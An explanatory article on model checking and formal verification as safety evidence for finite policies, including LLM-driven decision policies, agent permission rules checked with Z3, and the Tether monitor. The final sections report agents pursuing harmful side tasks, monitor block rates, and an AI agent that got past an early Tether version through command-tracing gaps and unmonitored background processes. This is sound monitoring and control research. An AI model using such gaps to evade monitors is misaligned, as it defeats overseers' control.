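# Model checking as evidence that a finite policy is safe

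## Model checking and finite policies

Model checking is an automatic method for deciding whether a finite description of a system has a stated property. A program called the checker takes a model of the system's behavior and a formal statement of what the system should or should not do, and examines every state the model can reach. If the statement fails somewhere, the checker normally returns a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. Engineers have used model checking for decades on circuits, communication protocols and spacecraft controllers. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, programs in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions such as calls to software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for such agents, and four of the 38 rely on model checking.

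A policy is a fixed rule that specifies which action or actions a system may take in each state. It is finite if someone can write it out in full over a finite number of states and actions. For a finite policy in a finite model, a checker with enough time and memory can determine whether a property holds. It is harder to judge how far that result shows that a system is safe, which depends first on exactly what the checker decides.

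The method grew out of work on programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems and banking networks. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed describing their correct behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, worked out how a program could test such a formula directly against a finite graph of a system's states. In *Model Checking* (2009), Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recall that people at first reacted mostly with confusion and disinterest. The three shared the 2007 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for the idea.

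### States, runs and policies

A customer-service agent that can issue refunds is an example small enough to work through completely. A gate, which is ordinary code, sits between the agent and the payment system and permits or refuses each request. The gate keeps two variables, v and r, which both start at 0. It always permits a check of the customer's identity, which sets v to 1. It permits a refund, which sets r to 1, only if v = 1 and r = 0. A condition like this, which must hold before an action can happen, is called a guard.

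A state is everything the model records about the system at one moment, in this case the pair (v, r). A transition is a step from one state to the next, labelled with the action that causes it. In *Principles of Model Checking*, Baier and Katoen (2008) define a transition system as a set S of states, a set Act of actions, a relation that gives the possible steps, a set of initial states, and a labelling that lists the basic facts true in each state. A run is a sequence s0, α1, s1, α2, s2, ... that begins in an initial state and in which each action labels a transition from the state before it to the state after it. A state is reachable if some finite run ends in it.

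| State (v, r) | Identity check leads to | Refund leads to | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,0) | refused | yes, initial state |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,1) | yes |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | refused | yes |
| (0,1) | (1,1) | refused | no |

Three of the four states are reachable. No run reaches (0,1), the state with a refund and no identity check. There are infinitely many runs because the agent may repeat the check any number of times.

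The gate is a permission policy, which fixes a set of allowed actions in each state and leaves the agent to choose among them. A decision policy chooses the action itself. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, define it as a function π: S → Act, which assigns one action to each state. In one of their examples, an LLM reads a description of a taxi's state on a grid, including its position, fuel and passenger, and names the next move. Their policies are memoryless, meaning that the action depends only on the present state. Any relevant history therefore has to be part of the state, as v and r are in the refund gate.

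Under a decision policy, only the environment's response remains open, so Gross and colleagues build only the part of the model that the policy's own actions can reach. Because their environments are partly random, they also compute the probability of failure. Under a permission policy, the checker has to follow every allowed action, since nobody knows in advance which one the agent will pick. This takes more work, but a pass for the refund gate then holds whichever LLM is behind the gate, however badly it reasons, provided that every refund request goes through the gate.

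*NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that compiles written company policies into gates of this kind on an agent's tool calls. In the customer-service experiments of *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a verifier has instructions to reject any tool that updates the database while the customer's identity is unconfirmed, and to approve tools that only look the customer up. This rule is almost the same as the refund gate's, but the verifier is an LLM following a prompt, which is not yet a finite policy. It would become one if somebody queried the LLM in every relevant state and fixed its answers. Gross and colleagues do roughly this by holding the LLM's random seed constant.

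### Properties and counterexamples

A property is a formal statement that the checker tests against the runs of the model. The refund gate has two:

- P1: no refund before an identity check.
- P2: no second refund.

Writing such statements precisely is useful even before any checker runs. Baier and Katoen report that engineers who formalised the requirements for part of a telephone protocol found that 55% of the original informal requirements were inconsistent.

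P1 and P2 are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. More exactly, every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that already contains the violation, and nothing that happens later can repair it. For example, a refund to an unchecked customer is a violation whatever the agent does next. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every customer who passes the check getting a refund. No finite run can refute this property, because the refund may still come. The gate does violate it, though, because the agent can check the identity and then repeat the check forever. A model checker reports such a violation as a path that ends in a loop.

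The wording of a requirement can mislead readers about whether it is a safety or a liveness property. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks LLM-written plans before they run. It verifies that each tool call meets its preconditions, that every possible run complies with the policy, and that the plan cannot get stuck partway. Baier and Katoen class this last requirement, freedom from deadlock, as a safety property, although "cannot get stuck" sounds like liveness. This makes sense because a finite run into the stuck state is enough to prove a violation.

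Some safety properties reduce to a condition on single states. Baier and Katoen call these invariants, and checking one means testing the condition in every reachable state. P1 reduces to the invariant "never v = 0 and r = 1". Nothing in the model sets v back to 0, so the gate can enter the state (0,1) only through a refund without a check. Baier and Katoen's example of a safety property that is not an invariant has the same form as P1. In it, a cash machine may pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. P1 can still be checked as an invariant because the gate records in v that the check took place.

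This applies to P2, because after a second refund r would equal 1, just as it does after the first, so no condition on v and r can distinguish the two situations. The usual remedy is to add a small observer to the model, a component that tracks the actions and, for P2, records whether there have been no refunds, one, or more than one. The checker then searches the gate and the observer together for a state in which the observer has recorded more than one refund.

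### Searching every reachable state

The search needs a set of visited states and a stack that holds the path from the initial state to the current one. The following simple version is close to an algorithm that Baier and Katoen give for invariants.

1. Put the initial state on the stack and mark it as visited.
2. Test the condition in a newly added state. If it fails, stop: the stack, read from bottom to top, is a counterexample, a concrete run that violates the property.
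3. Otherwise look for a transition from the top state to an unvisited state. If there is one, put that state on the stack, mark it, and go back to step 2.
4. If there is none, remove the top state and repeat step 3 with the state below it.
5. When the stack is empty, every reachable state has passed, and the property holds.

For P1, the search starts at (0,0), where the condition holds. The only transition from there, an identity check, leads to (1,0), where the condition also holds. From (1,0), another identity check returns to the same state, and the refund leads to (1,1), where the condition holds again. In (1,1), the gate blocks further refunds and an identity check changes nothing. The search then backtracks and ends after three states and four transitions, so P1 holds. For P2, the checker also tracks the observer's count, which is zero in the first two states and one in the third. No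 transition raises it above one, so P2 holds as well.

Checking three states covers infinitely many runs because what can happen next depends only on the current state. The same things can happen after a second visit to (1,0) as after the first. This remains true for P2 because the observer adds the relevant history to the state.

If the programmer removes only the first guard, on v, the gate permits a refund whenever r = 0. The checker then returns a one-step counterexample to P1, in which a refund takes the gate from (0,0) to (0,1), where v = 0 and r = 1. P2 still holds. If the programmer instead removes only the guard on r, the reachable states are the same three as in the correct gate, so a list of them would not reveal the error. P1 still holds, but the run "check, refund, refund" violates P2.

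Counterexamples like these are a large part of the method's appeal. According to Clarke and colleagues, some people use model checkers only to find them.

Search time grows in proportion to the number of reachable states and transitions, and even a small program can have many states. Katoen (2019), in *Transition Systems*, gives the example of a program with ten locations in its code, three true-or-false variables and five variables with ten values each. It can have up to 10 × 2³ × 10⁵ states, or eight million (the lecture slides misprint the product as 800,000). Adding an array of 50 bits multiplies that by 2⁵⁰, about a million billion. This growth is called the state explosion problem. Baier and Katoen estimated in 2008 that checkers that list states one at a time can handle about 10⁸ to 10⁹ states, and that far more are possible for particular problems where a compact representation works.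 If memory runs out before the search finishes, the result is inconclusive.

### Testing and proof by hand

Testing means running the real system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what should have happened. Unlike model checking, it exercises the actual product, but it covers only the runs somebody tried. For example, a tester who requests only one refund per customer will never notice that the guard on r is missing.

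Errors that testing misses often depend on timing. Baier and Katoen give an example with three processes that share a number x. The first adds 1 if x is below 200, the second subtracts 1 if x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 when it reaches 200. The value of x can fall to −1, even though these checks seem to keep it between 0 and 200. This happens if the second process checks x when it is 200, the third then resets x to 0, and the second then subtracts 1. A test would have to produce that exact order of events to reveal the error, whereas an exhaustive search always includes it. They also report that model checking found five previously unknown errors in a module of the controller for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, and that a bug identical to one that model checking had found escaped testing and caused a deadlock during a flight experiment 96 million kilometres from Earth.

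Proof by hand is older than model checking, and in the 1960s it was the main way to be certain that a program was correct. A person proves the program correct from axioms and rules of inference. Clarke and colleagues recall that this worked for small programs, but that it scaled badly and even a short program might need a long proof. It also gives limited help in finding bugs, because when a proof attempt fails, the fault may lie with the program or with the person writing the proof.

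P1 is easy to prove by hand for the refund gate. A refund requires v = 1, no action sets v back to 0, and no refund has happened at the start, so v = 1 whenever a refund has happened. This proof doesn't require listing the states, and it would still work if r were a counter with no upper limit, whereas the search above covers only the finite model it is given. For larger policies, the search is usually easier than a hand proof because it doesn't require insight into why the property holds.

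### What a pass lets someone claim

A pass supports the claim that a specific policy satisfies specific properties in a specific model, according to a specific checker and its settings. In the example, the gate with both guards satisfies P1 and P2 in the table's four-state model, according to a search that ran until no unvisited state remained.

Each part of that claim can fail. The policy that was checked may not be the one in use, because someone edited the gate after the check or installed a different file. The model may leave out something the real system does. For example, the running gate may test r and update it in two separate steps, so that two simultaneous requests both get through. The properties may not cover what people meant by "safe". P1 and P2, for instance, don't rule out a refund of the wrong amount. The checker may have a bug that makes it wrongly report a pass. The settings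 may have stopped the search early, for example after a fixed number of steps, in which case the pass covers only runs up to that length.

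## Checking a decision policy in a model of its environment

The refund gate's environment is predictable, because a permitted refund always goes through. Most decision policies must act under uncertainty. A robot may slip, and a blood bank doesn't know tomorrow's demand. Some small chance of reaching the bad state often remains whatever the policy does, so the property to check is usually a limit on that probability, such as "the robot crashes with probability at most 0.01". Probabilistic model checking computes the probability from a model and compares it with the limit.

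### Decision processes and induced chains

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP as having finitely many states and actions, like the refund gate's transition system, with a probability added to each step. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For every action available in a state, these probabilities add up to 1. "Markov" means that they depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

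An MDP leaves the choice of action open. A memoryless decision policy π settles it in every state, and what remains is a Markov chain, in which each state has a single probability distribution over next states:

P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′)

Researchers call this the induced chain. It contains no more choices, so an event such as "the robot ever crashes" has one definite probability.

A checker can also analyze the MDP without fixing a policy and compute the highest or lowest probability that any policy could achieve. Volk and colleagues do this for First Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives, and find that the best possible policy wins with probability 0.63. They then fix that policy, build its induced chain, and find that the players pick all the cherries in time with probability 0.77. A policy that aims only for cherries achieves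 0.91. A policy that is optimal for one property therefore still needs a separate check for each other property.

### A fast and a slow action

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross an icy yard. It makes a decision in only one state, "yard", where it can go fast or slow. Each attempt ends in a crash, at the goal, or still in the yard:

| Action | Crash | Goal | Stay in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
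| Fast | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Slow | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.5 |

The property requires the probability of ever crashing, x, to be at most 0.01. If the policy always goes fast, the robot crashes on each attempt with probability 0.02 and stays in the yard with probability 0.10, where it faces the same risk again. So x = 0.02 + 0.10x, which gives x = 0.02/0.90, or about 0.022. If the policy always goes slow, x = 0.001 + 0.5x, so x = 0.002. Only the slow policy passes, if the probabilities in the table are right.

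Checking only single attempts can give the wrong answer. For example, a third action might have a 0.008 probability of crashing and a 0.5 probability of staying in the yard. The crash probability of each attempt is below the limit of 0.01, but if the policy repeats the action for as long as it stays in the yard, the probability of ever crashing is 0.008/0.5 = 0.016.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise from multi-step verification. A step-wise check tests whether a policy ever picks an unsafe action within a given range of inputs, such as "forward" when the sensors show an obstacle straight ahead. It needs no model of the environment and has the most mature tools, but it can't detect risk that builds up over a run. Multi-step verification can detect that risk, but it needs a model of the environment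 and much more computation.

### The equations for any number of states

For a set B of bad states, let x_s be the probability of ever reaching B from state s in the induced chain. Then:

- x_s = 1 if s is in B;
- x_s = 0 if no path from s leads to B;
- x_s = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x_s′ otherwise, where the sum runs over all next states s′.

*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) gives equations of this kind and states that they have exactly one solution. Uniqueness requires the rule for zero. The robot stays at the goal forever, so without that rule the goal's equation would be x_goal = x_goal, which is true of any number. An ordinary graph search finds such states before the arithmetic begins.

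Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker, can solve the equations directly or by value iteration (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*). Value iteration starts with 1 for the bad states and 0 for all others, then applies the sum repeatedly until the values barely change. For "fast" it produces 0.02, then 0.022, then 0.0222. After k rounds, the value is the probability of a crash within k steps. Stopping after finitely many rounds leaves a small numerical error.

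### Building only what the policy can reach

COOL-MC is a tool that connects trained policies to Storm. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, built it for policies from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The user describes the environment in a modelling language called PRISM. With 0 for the yard, 1 for a crash and 2 for the goal, the robot's two actions look like this:

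```
[fast] s=0 -> 0.02:(s'=1) + 0.88:(s'=2) + 0.10:(s'=0);
[slow] s=0 -> 0.001:(s'=1) + 0.499:(s'=2) + 0.5:(s'=0);
```

Each line of the model has an action, a guard and the possible outcomes with their probabilities. The user also supplies the policy and a property to check, here P≤0.01(F crash), which means that the probability of eventually crashing is at most 0.01.

1. Start with the initial state.
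2. Ask the policy for its action in that state.
3. Look up the action in the MDP and add only the states it can lead to, with their probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state until no new ones appear.
5. Storm solves the equations for the finished chain and compares the result with the limit.

If the policy chooses "slow", the line for "fast" is not added to the chain. COOL-MC needs only the actions the policy chooses, so the number of layers in a neural network doesn't matter, although the number of reachable states does.

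Checking only the chain induced by the policy saves more when the policy visits less of the environment. In one taxi task, the full MDP has 8,576 states and the induced chain has 252. In a collision-avoidance task on a 10 × 10 grid, the full MDP has about 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The induced chain still has a million states but only 29 million transitions, and the whole check took just under an hour. On a 12 × 12 grid, even the induced chain was too large for the check to finish.

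In *COOL-MC*, a case study with the same tool, Gross (2026) checked a neural network that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets keep for only about five days, so over-ordering wastes them and under-ordering risks a shortage. Under the network's policy, the blood bank had a 2.9% probability of running out within 200 steps and a 1.1% probability of filling the store. The shortage figure depends on the 200-step horizon, because in a finite chain where a shortage remains possible from every state, the probability that one eventually happens is 1, however good the policy.

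### Language models as policies

In their October 2025 study, Gross and colleagues used the same procedure with a large language model in place of the trained network. Their policy has three parts:

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The encoder I turns a state into a written prompt, the language model f replies, and the parser O turns the reply into an action. The experiments used five small open models that ran on a single machine. In Taxi, the policy must not run out of fuel. Frozen Lake is a 4 × 4 grid with four holes, where a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. In Stock Market, a trader must avoid losing all money and stocks. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome, with the number of reachable states in brackets.

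| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: in the water | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Trained neural network | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

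The language models mostly did worse than the trained network, but they were small even by 2025 standards, so the results don't indicate how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The study is more useful for what it shows about the method.

Mistral's zero on Frozen Lake, apparently the best result in that column, means that its policy never falls into the water. The policy also never reaches the goal, because it can reach only four states and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven. A policy that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top row would produce those four states and the ten transitions that the study reports.

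DeepSeek's zero on Taxi has a different weakness, because the parser may have contributed to the pass. Two of DeepSeek's answers were faulty, and the parser can fall back on a preset action when it can't find a valid one.

The checks were also slow, mainly because the language models took a long time to answer. DeepSeek took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

### What has to stay fixed

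A language model maps text to text. It becomes a decision policy only when combined with a particular encoder and parser, and changing either can change the action in some state. The encoder also limits what the policy can respond to. In Taxi, for example, the prompt gives the position and the fuel level but not the passenger's location, so the policy's action can't depend on where the passenger is.

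The random seed matters because a language model usually draws each token (a word or part of one) at random from a probability distribution. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list what has to be the same for a model to repeat its output: the weights, the full input, the decoding procedure, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment.

The numerical environment is easy to overlook. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always taking the most probable token to remove the random draw. One model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups with a common 16-bit number format, and zero with 32-bit numbers. The variation comes from rounding. The order of additions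 changes the last digits of the results, which can be enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first.

A policy checked on one server may behave slightly differently on another, even with the same seed. Recording the policy's answers in a table and using those avoids this, but the table covers only the states that the check reached.

A checker can underestimate the risk of a crash if the policy depends on memory. Suppose the prompt includes the robot's earlier attempts, and its language model picks "slow" on the first attempt and "fast" on every later one. A checker that queries the model once, with an empty history, records "slow" for every attempt and reports a crash probability of 0.002. The true probability is 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.0222, or about 0.012, which is over the limit.

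As with the refund gate, the state has to include the history, which here means splitting "yard" into "first attempt" and "later attempt". Dantas and colleagues describe models of AI agents whose states include the memory and the history of tool calls. This is practical when the memory can take only a few values, but free text can take far more. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of just 20 tokens. COOL-MC's check of the collision-avoidance task failed at only three million states.

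**Sampling.** If the policy draws its action at random each time, the induced chain has to average over the actions. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, weight each action by its probability π(a|s):

P_π(s, s′) = Σ π(a|s) · P(s, a, s′)

If the robot goes slow 60% of the time and fast 40%, each attempt has a 0.0086 probability of a crash and a 0.34 probability of leaving the robot in the yard. The probability of ever crashing is then 0.0086/(1 − 0.34), or about 0.013, so the policy fails. A check that kept only the most probable action, going slow, would compute 0.002 and pass the policy.

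Gross and Spieker found the largest possible gap of this kind in a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber. The probability of a collision was 0 when the model included only the most probable action in each state, but 1 under the actual policy, which samples its actions. Including the sampled actions also increased the chain from 8,192 states to 40,960.

The method needs the action probabilities. The 2025 study couldn't use it for language models because the software that ran them didn't give access to the token probabilities. Without these, a checker can still allow any available action at each step and compute the worst case over all policies. For the yard this gives 0.022, which is a correct upper bound, but judging policies by it would also mean rejecting one that always goes slow.

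### Policies written directly as weights

Many of these complications disappear if the language model writes the policy instead of being the policy. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (November 2026), Gross gave language models the PRISM description of a task, a property and the shape of a small neural network, and had them write every weight as a number. The network was not trained. An optional second step shows the language model the states where its network picks a suboptimal action, so that it can edit the weights. COOL-MC then checks the network, and if the property fails, the language model gets the computed probability and tries again.

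The network doesn't change once it is written, so the check is repeatable, even though another run of the language model might produce different weights. The policy also includes a rule outside the network. If the network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order.

Gross used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with three runs each on three tasks. Storm built models with 17 states for Frozen Lake, 8,560 for a taxi that must complete two jobs, and 14,551 for Stock Market. The networks had one or two hidden layers of 16 or 32 neurons. In all 18 runs, the first network reached the best probability that any policy can achieve, which was 1 for the taxi and the stock market and 0.822 for reaching the goal on Frozen Lake. The trained network's 0.18 risk of falling into the water, shown in the table above, is therefore about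 as low as possible for a policy that heads for the goal.

Gross then checked the six taxi networks, unchanged, in a model with three jobs and 16,496 states. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two-job check couldn't have revealed this, because its runs ended at the second job and the two networks failed after that point.

A stricter property required the taxi to finish both jobs and, until then, never to carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. All six new runs produced a network that satisfied it. In one run, the first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but still met the requirement with probability 1, because its mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome. The editing step raised the share of optimal actions, the usual measure of accuracy, to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement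 fell to 0. Only the check of the whole chain exposed this failure, and one round of feedback from the checker repaired it.

### After retraining

Retraining can do the same thing on a larger scale. The new policy's induced chain may include states that the old policy never visited and the old check did not cover. In the yard, a single changed answer raises the probability of a crash from 0.002 to 0.022.

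Policies trained for the same task can differ in how safely they behave. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) describes using verification to choose among candidate policies for one robot, discarding those that might collide or drive in endless loops. The tool COOL-MC is also meant for repeated checks at any stage of training.

An old result still holds if the new policy picks the same action in every state of the old induced chain. The new chain is then identical, whatever the policy does in other states. This can be checked with one query per state, or 252 for the trained taxi policy, without solving any new equations. Retraining is also safe if the worst case over all policies in the MDP is within the limit. The yard doesn't meet that condition, since its worst case is 0.022.

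In all other cases, someone has to run the check again, even if the changed action turns out not to matter. Gross replaced the platelet policy's medium-large orders with smaller ones, checked the altered policy, and found that the probabilities of a shortage and of a full store hardly changed.

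## Checking the permission rules of an AI agent

An AI agent's rules are usually a permission policy, which describes the allowed requests by tool, file, network address or amount. The refund gate had only four states, so a checker could visit them one by one, but a realistic policy has to handle any amount and any file name, which makes far too many requests to list. The rules are short, though, and a program called a solver can treat them as a formula and check all the requests at once.

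The basic check compares the rules with a boundary, a separate and usually simpler statement of what the agent must never do. It tests whether the rules allow any request that the boundary forbids. Engineers call this a containment question because, if there is no such request, everything the rules allow lies inside the boundary.

### From two rules to a formula

Suppose the customer-service agent has tools called orders.view, orders.refund and orders.credit, where the last one adds store credit to a customer's account. It works under two rules:

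- Rule 1: allow any tool that matches `orders.*`. The star is a wildcard, which stands for any text.
- Rule 2: deny `orders.refund` if the amount is over $100.

A denial overrides a permission, and the gate refuses anything that no rule allows. The boundary is that the agent must never give a customer more than $100 in one call, whether as a refund or as credit.

Let t be the name of the tool and a the amount. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the rules allow a request if

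A(t, a) = (t starts with "orders.") ∧ ¬(t = "orders.refund" ∧ a > 100)

and the boundary forbids it if

F(t, a) = (t = "orders.refund" ∨ t = "orders.credit") ∧ a > 100.

The containment question is whether any values of t and a make A ∧ F true. Z3, an open-source solver from Microsoft Research, accepts it in this form:

```
(declare-const t String)
(declare-const a Int)
(assert (str.prefixof "orders." t))
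(assert (not (and (= t "orders.refund") (> a 100))))
(assert (or (= t "orders.refund") (= t "orders.credit")))
(assert (> a 100))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The first two assertions are the rules and the next two are the boundary. The last one requires a to be over 100, so the second assertion rules out orders.refund. That leaves orders.credit, which starts with "orders.". The solver returns "satisfiable" and values that make the formula true, such as t = "orders.credit" and a = 101. This counterexample shows that the rules allow $101 of store credit. The wildcard also permits the credit tool, and whoever wrote rule 2 was thinking only of refunds.

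Making rule 2 deny both tools above $100 repairs the policy. The formula then requires F to be true and false at once, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no values of t and a satisfy it. This result covers every whole-number amount and every possible tool name, although the solver never tried them individually.

The result applies only to this formula. If the company later adds a tool called orders.giftcard, rule 1 will allow it at any amount and the check will still pass, because the boundary doesn't cover gift cards. A set of rules that denied everything would also pass, so it is worth checking that the rules still allow an ordinary $50 refund. A solver can also return "unknown", for instance when it runs out of time, which doesn't count as a pass.

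### Solvers for single requests

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a verifier, built on Z3, for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. Google released it mainly because AI agents now write and edit policies, and an agent can fit a policy to the existing tests while getting other cases wrong.

The verifier can compare two versions of a rule by checking containment in both directions. In Google's example, the original rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production. An AI agent shortens it but leaves out a pair of brackets. The verifier reports that the new version also allows port 443 outside production. A test that tried only production requests would have missed this.

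The verifier can also check whether some assumptions guarantee a result. In one example, a policy controls which programs may run in a company's systems. The user assumes that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and asserts that the policy refuses it. The verifier finds an exception, because an earlier rule admits any privileged program into production, even without approval.

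The verifier returns "inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a custom function it can't interpret. Google therefore promises that every violation the verifier reports is real, but doesn't promise the same for passes. For nested data, such as lists inside lists, the user limits how deep the verifier checks, and a pass presumably covers only data within that limit.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox that restricts an agent's access to files and the network, also has a containment check that uses Z3. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check covers single actions, as does the solver analysis for Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language.

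### Covering every sequence of actions

Checking each request on its own isn't enough when the right decision depends on what happened earlier. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but a monitor should allow the first and deny the second.

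The remedy is the same as for the refund gate: put the relevant history into the state. The check then has to cover every sequence of actions, which it can do by induction. Choose a condition I that should hold in every state, and show that it holds at the start. Then ask the solver whether one allowed action can break it:

I(S) ∧ (the policy allows action x in state S) ∧ ¬I(δ(S, x))

Here δ(S, x) is the state that follows S after action x. If no S and x satisfy this formula, I holds after one action, therefore after two, and so on for any finite number of actions.

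The hand proof of P1, "no refund before an identity check", was an induction of this kind, with "never v = 0 and r = 1" as I. When the formula is satisfiable, the rules may still be sound, because the solver may have returned a state S that no run can reach. The engineer then has to check whether S is reachable and, if it isn't, strengthen I to exclude it.

### Tether's policy language

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues published in November 2026, applies this reasoning to agents that run arbitrary commands on a Linux computer. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and records the command's calls to the operating system. From these calls it infers a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds of action, including read, copy, upload and gain administrator rights. If the policy allows every action in the sequence, Tether makes the command's changes permanent.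 Otherwise it discards the changes. A local proxy holds back each network request until the policy has allowed it.

The state has three parts:

- σ gives a label to every file and network address. The labels for confidentiality are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, in rising order. A second label records whether the data is Trusted or Untrusted.
- T is the combined label of everything the agent has read so far.
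- P is the agent's privilege level, either user or administrator.

When a file is copied, the new file gets the source's label. After the agent in the example copies the inventory, the report file is Sensitive, so a rule that lets only Public files leave the computer stops the second upload.

Users write rules in a small language inside Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. A rule against reading secrets looks roughly like this, where `.C` picks out the confidentiality label and ⊑ means "is no higher than":

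```
rule no_secret_read : on read(file, key)
  if σ[file, key].C ⊑ Sensitive
  then allow else deny "secret"
```

If any matching rule denies an action, the policy denies it, regardless of the order of the rules. A policy can also "require" another policy, and an action must then pass both. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that no added rule can bypass a requirement.

### Seven invariants and one theorem

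The policy in their experiments has 24 rules in four parts, plus many lists of exceptions. Nobody could be sure of its overall effect just by reading it, so the team stated seven invariants and proved that the policy guarantees them.

| Invariant | What the policy guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the agent starts without Secret data, none ever reaches it. |
| No tainted escalation | Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it can't gain higher privileges. |
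| System integrity | The agent can't change, create or delete protected system files, apart from listed exceptions. |
| No tainted protected edits | Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it can't change any protected file outside the caches. |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services. |
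| Host blocklist | No data goes to a blocked host. |
| Host allowlist | If a task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent can use only those, local hosts and the application's services. |

The first invariant, that T's confidentiality label is at most Sensitive, shows how the induction works. Only two actions can raise T, reading a resource and receiving data from the network, and each replaces T with the higher of T and the label of the source. The policy denies both actions when the source is Secret. The higher of two labels that are at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive, so no allowed action breaks the invariant. The other 22 rules can't change this, because they can only deny more actions.

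This argument covers only labels. The invariant also requires that no data that was Secret at the start reach the agent, even through copies, so the proof must also show that labels follow the data as it moves.

The theorem in Lean states that all seven invariants hold for every initial state and every finite sequence of abstract actions that the policy allows, however long. A language model drafts the proof, and Lean checks it and rejects it if it is faulty. If no proof succeeds, the language model searches for a sequence that breaks an invariant. If it doesn't find one within its budget, the question stays open.

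All seven are safety properties. A monitor that can only stop actions can't enforce a liveness property, such as the agent eventually finishing its task.

### Tether's measured results

The theorem doesn't show whether the policy is usable, or whether Tether infers the right abstract actions from real commands. To test this, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned work, and in others it also pursued a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that uses a language model to review each command. The reviewing model in this test was Claude Sonnet 5.

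| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode blocked fewer harmless runs when it had the policy in writing, but it applied the policy inconsistently and sometimes allowed requests to hosts outside the permitted list.

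Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and seven from undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues think Tether was right to stop these. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files whether or not the agent uses their contents. Tether can detect only that the command opened the files, so it has to treat their contents as used.

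The perfect score covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and Tether had a model of the action's effects. Tether can't yet follow what happens inside databases and background processes, although a stricter policy can block them entirely. The team counts another 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs that depend on the meaning of what the agent writes, such as harmful code in a file it may edit, which no rule about data flows can catch. The false alarm rate may also be higher outside these benchmarks, because the team refined the policy on runs from them until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones.

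In a further experiment, an AI agent tried to get past Tether on ten tasks. It succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. The gaps it exposed were in how Tether traced commands. The theorem could not have revealed them, because it starts from the abstract actions and assumes that Tether inferred them correctly.

### AWS Greenlight

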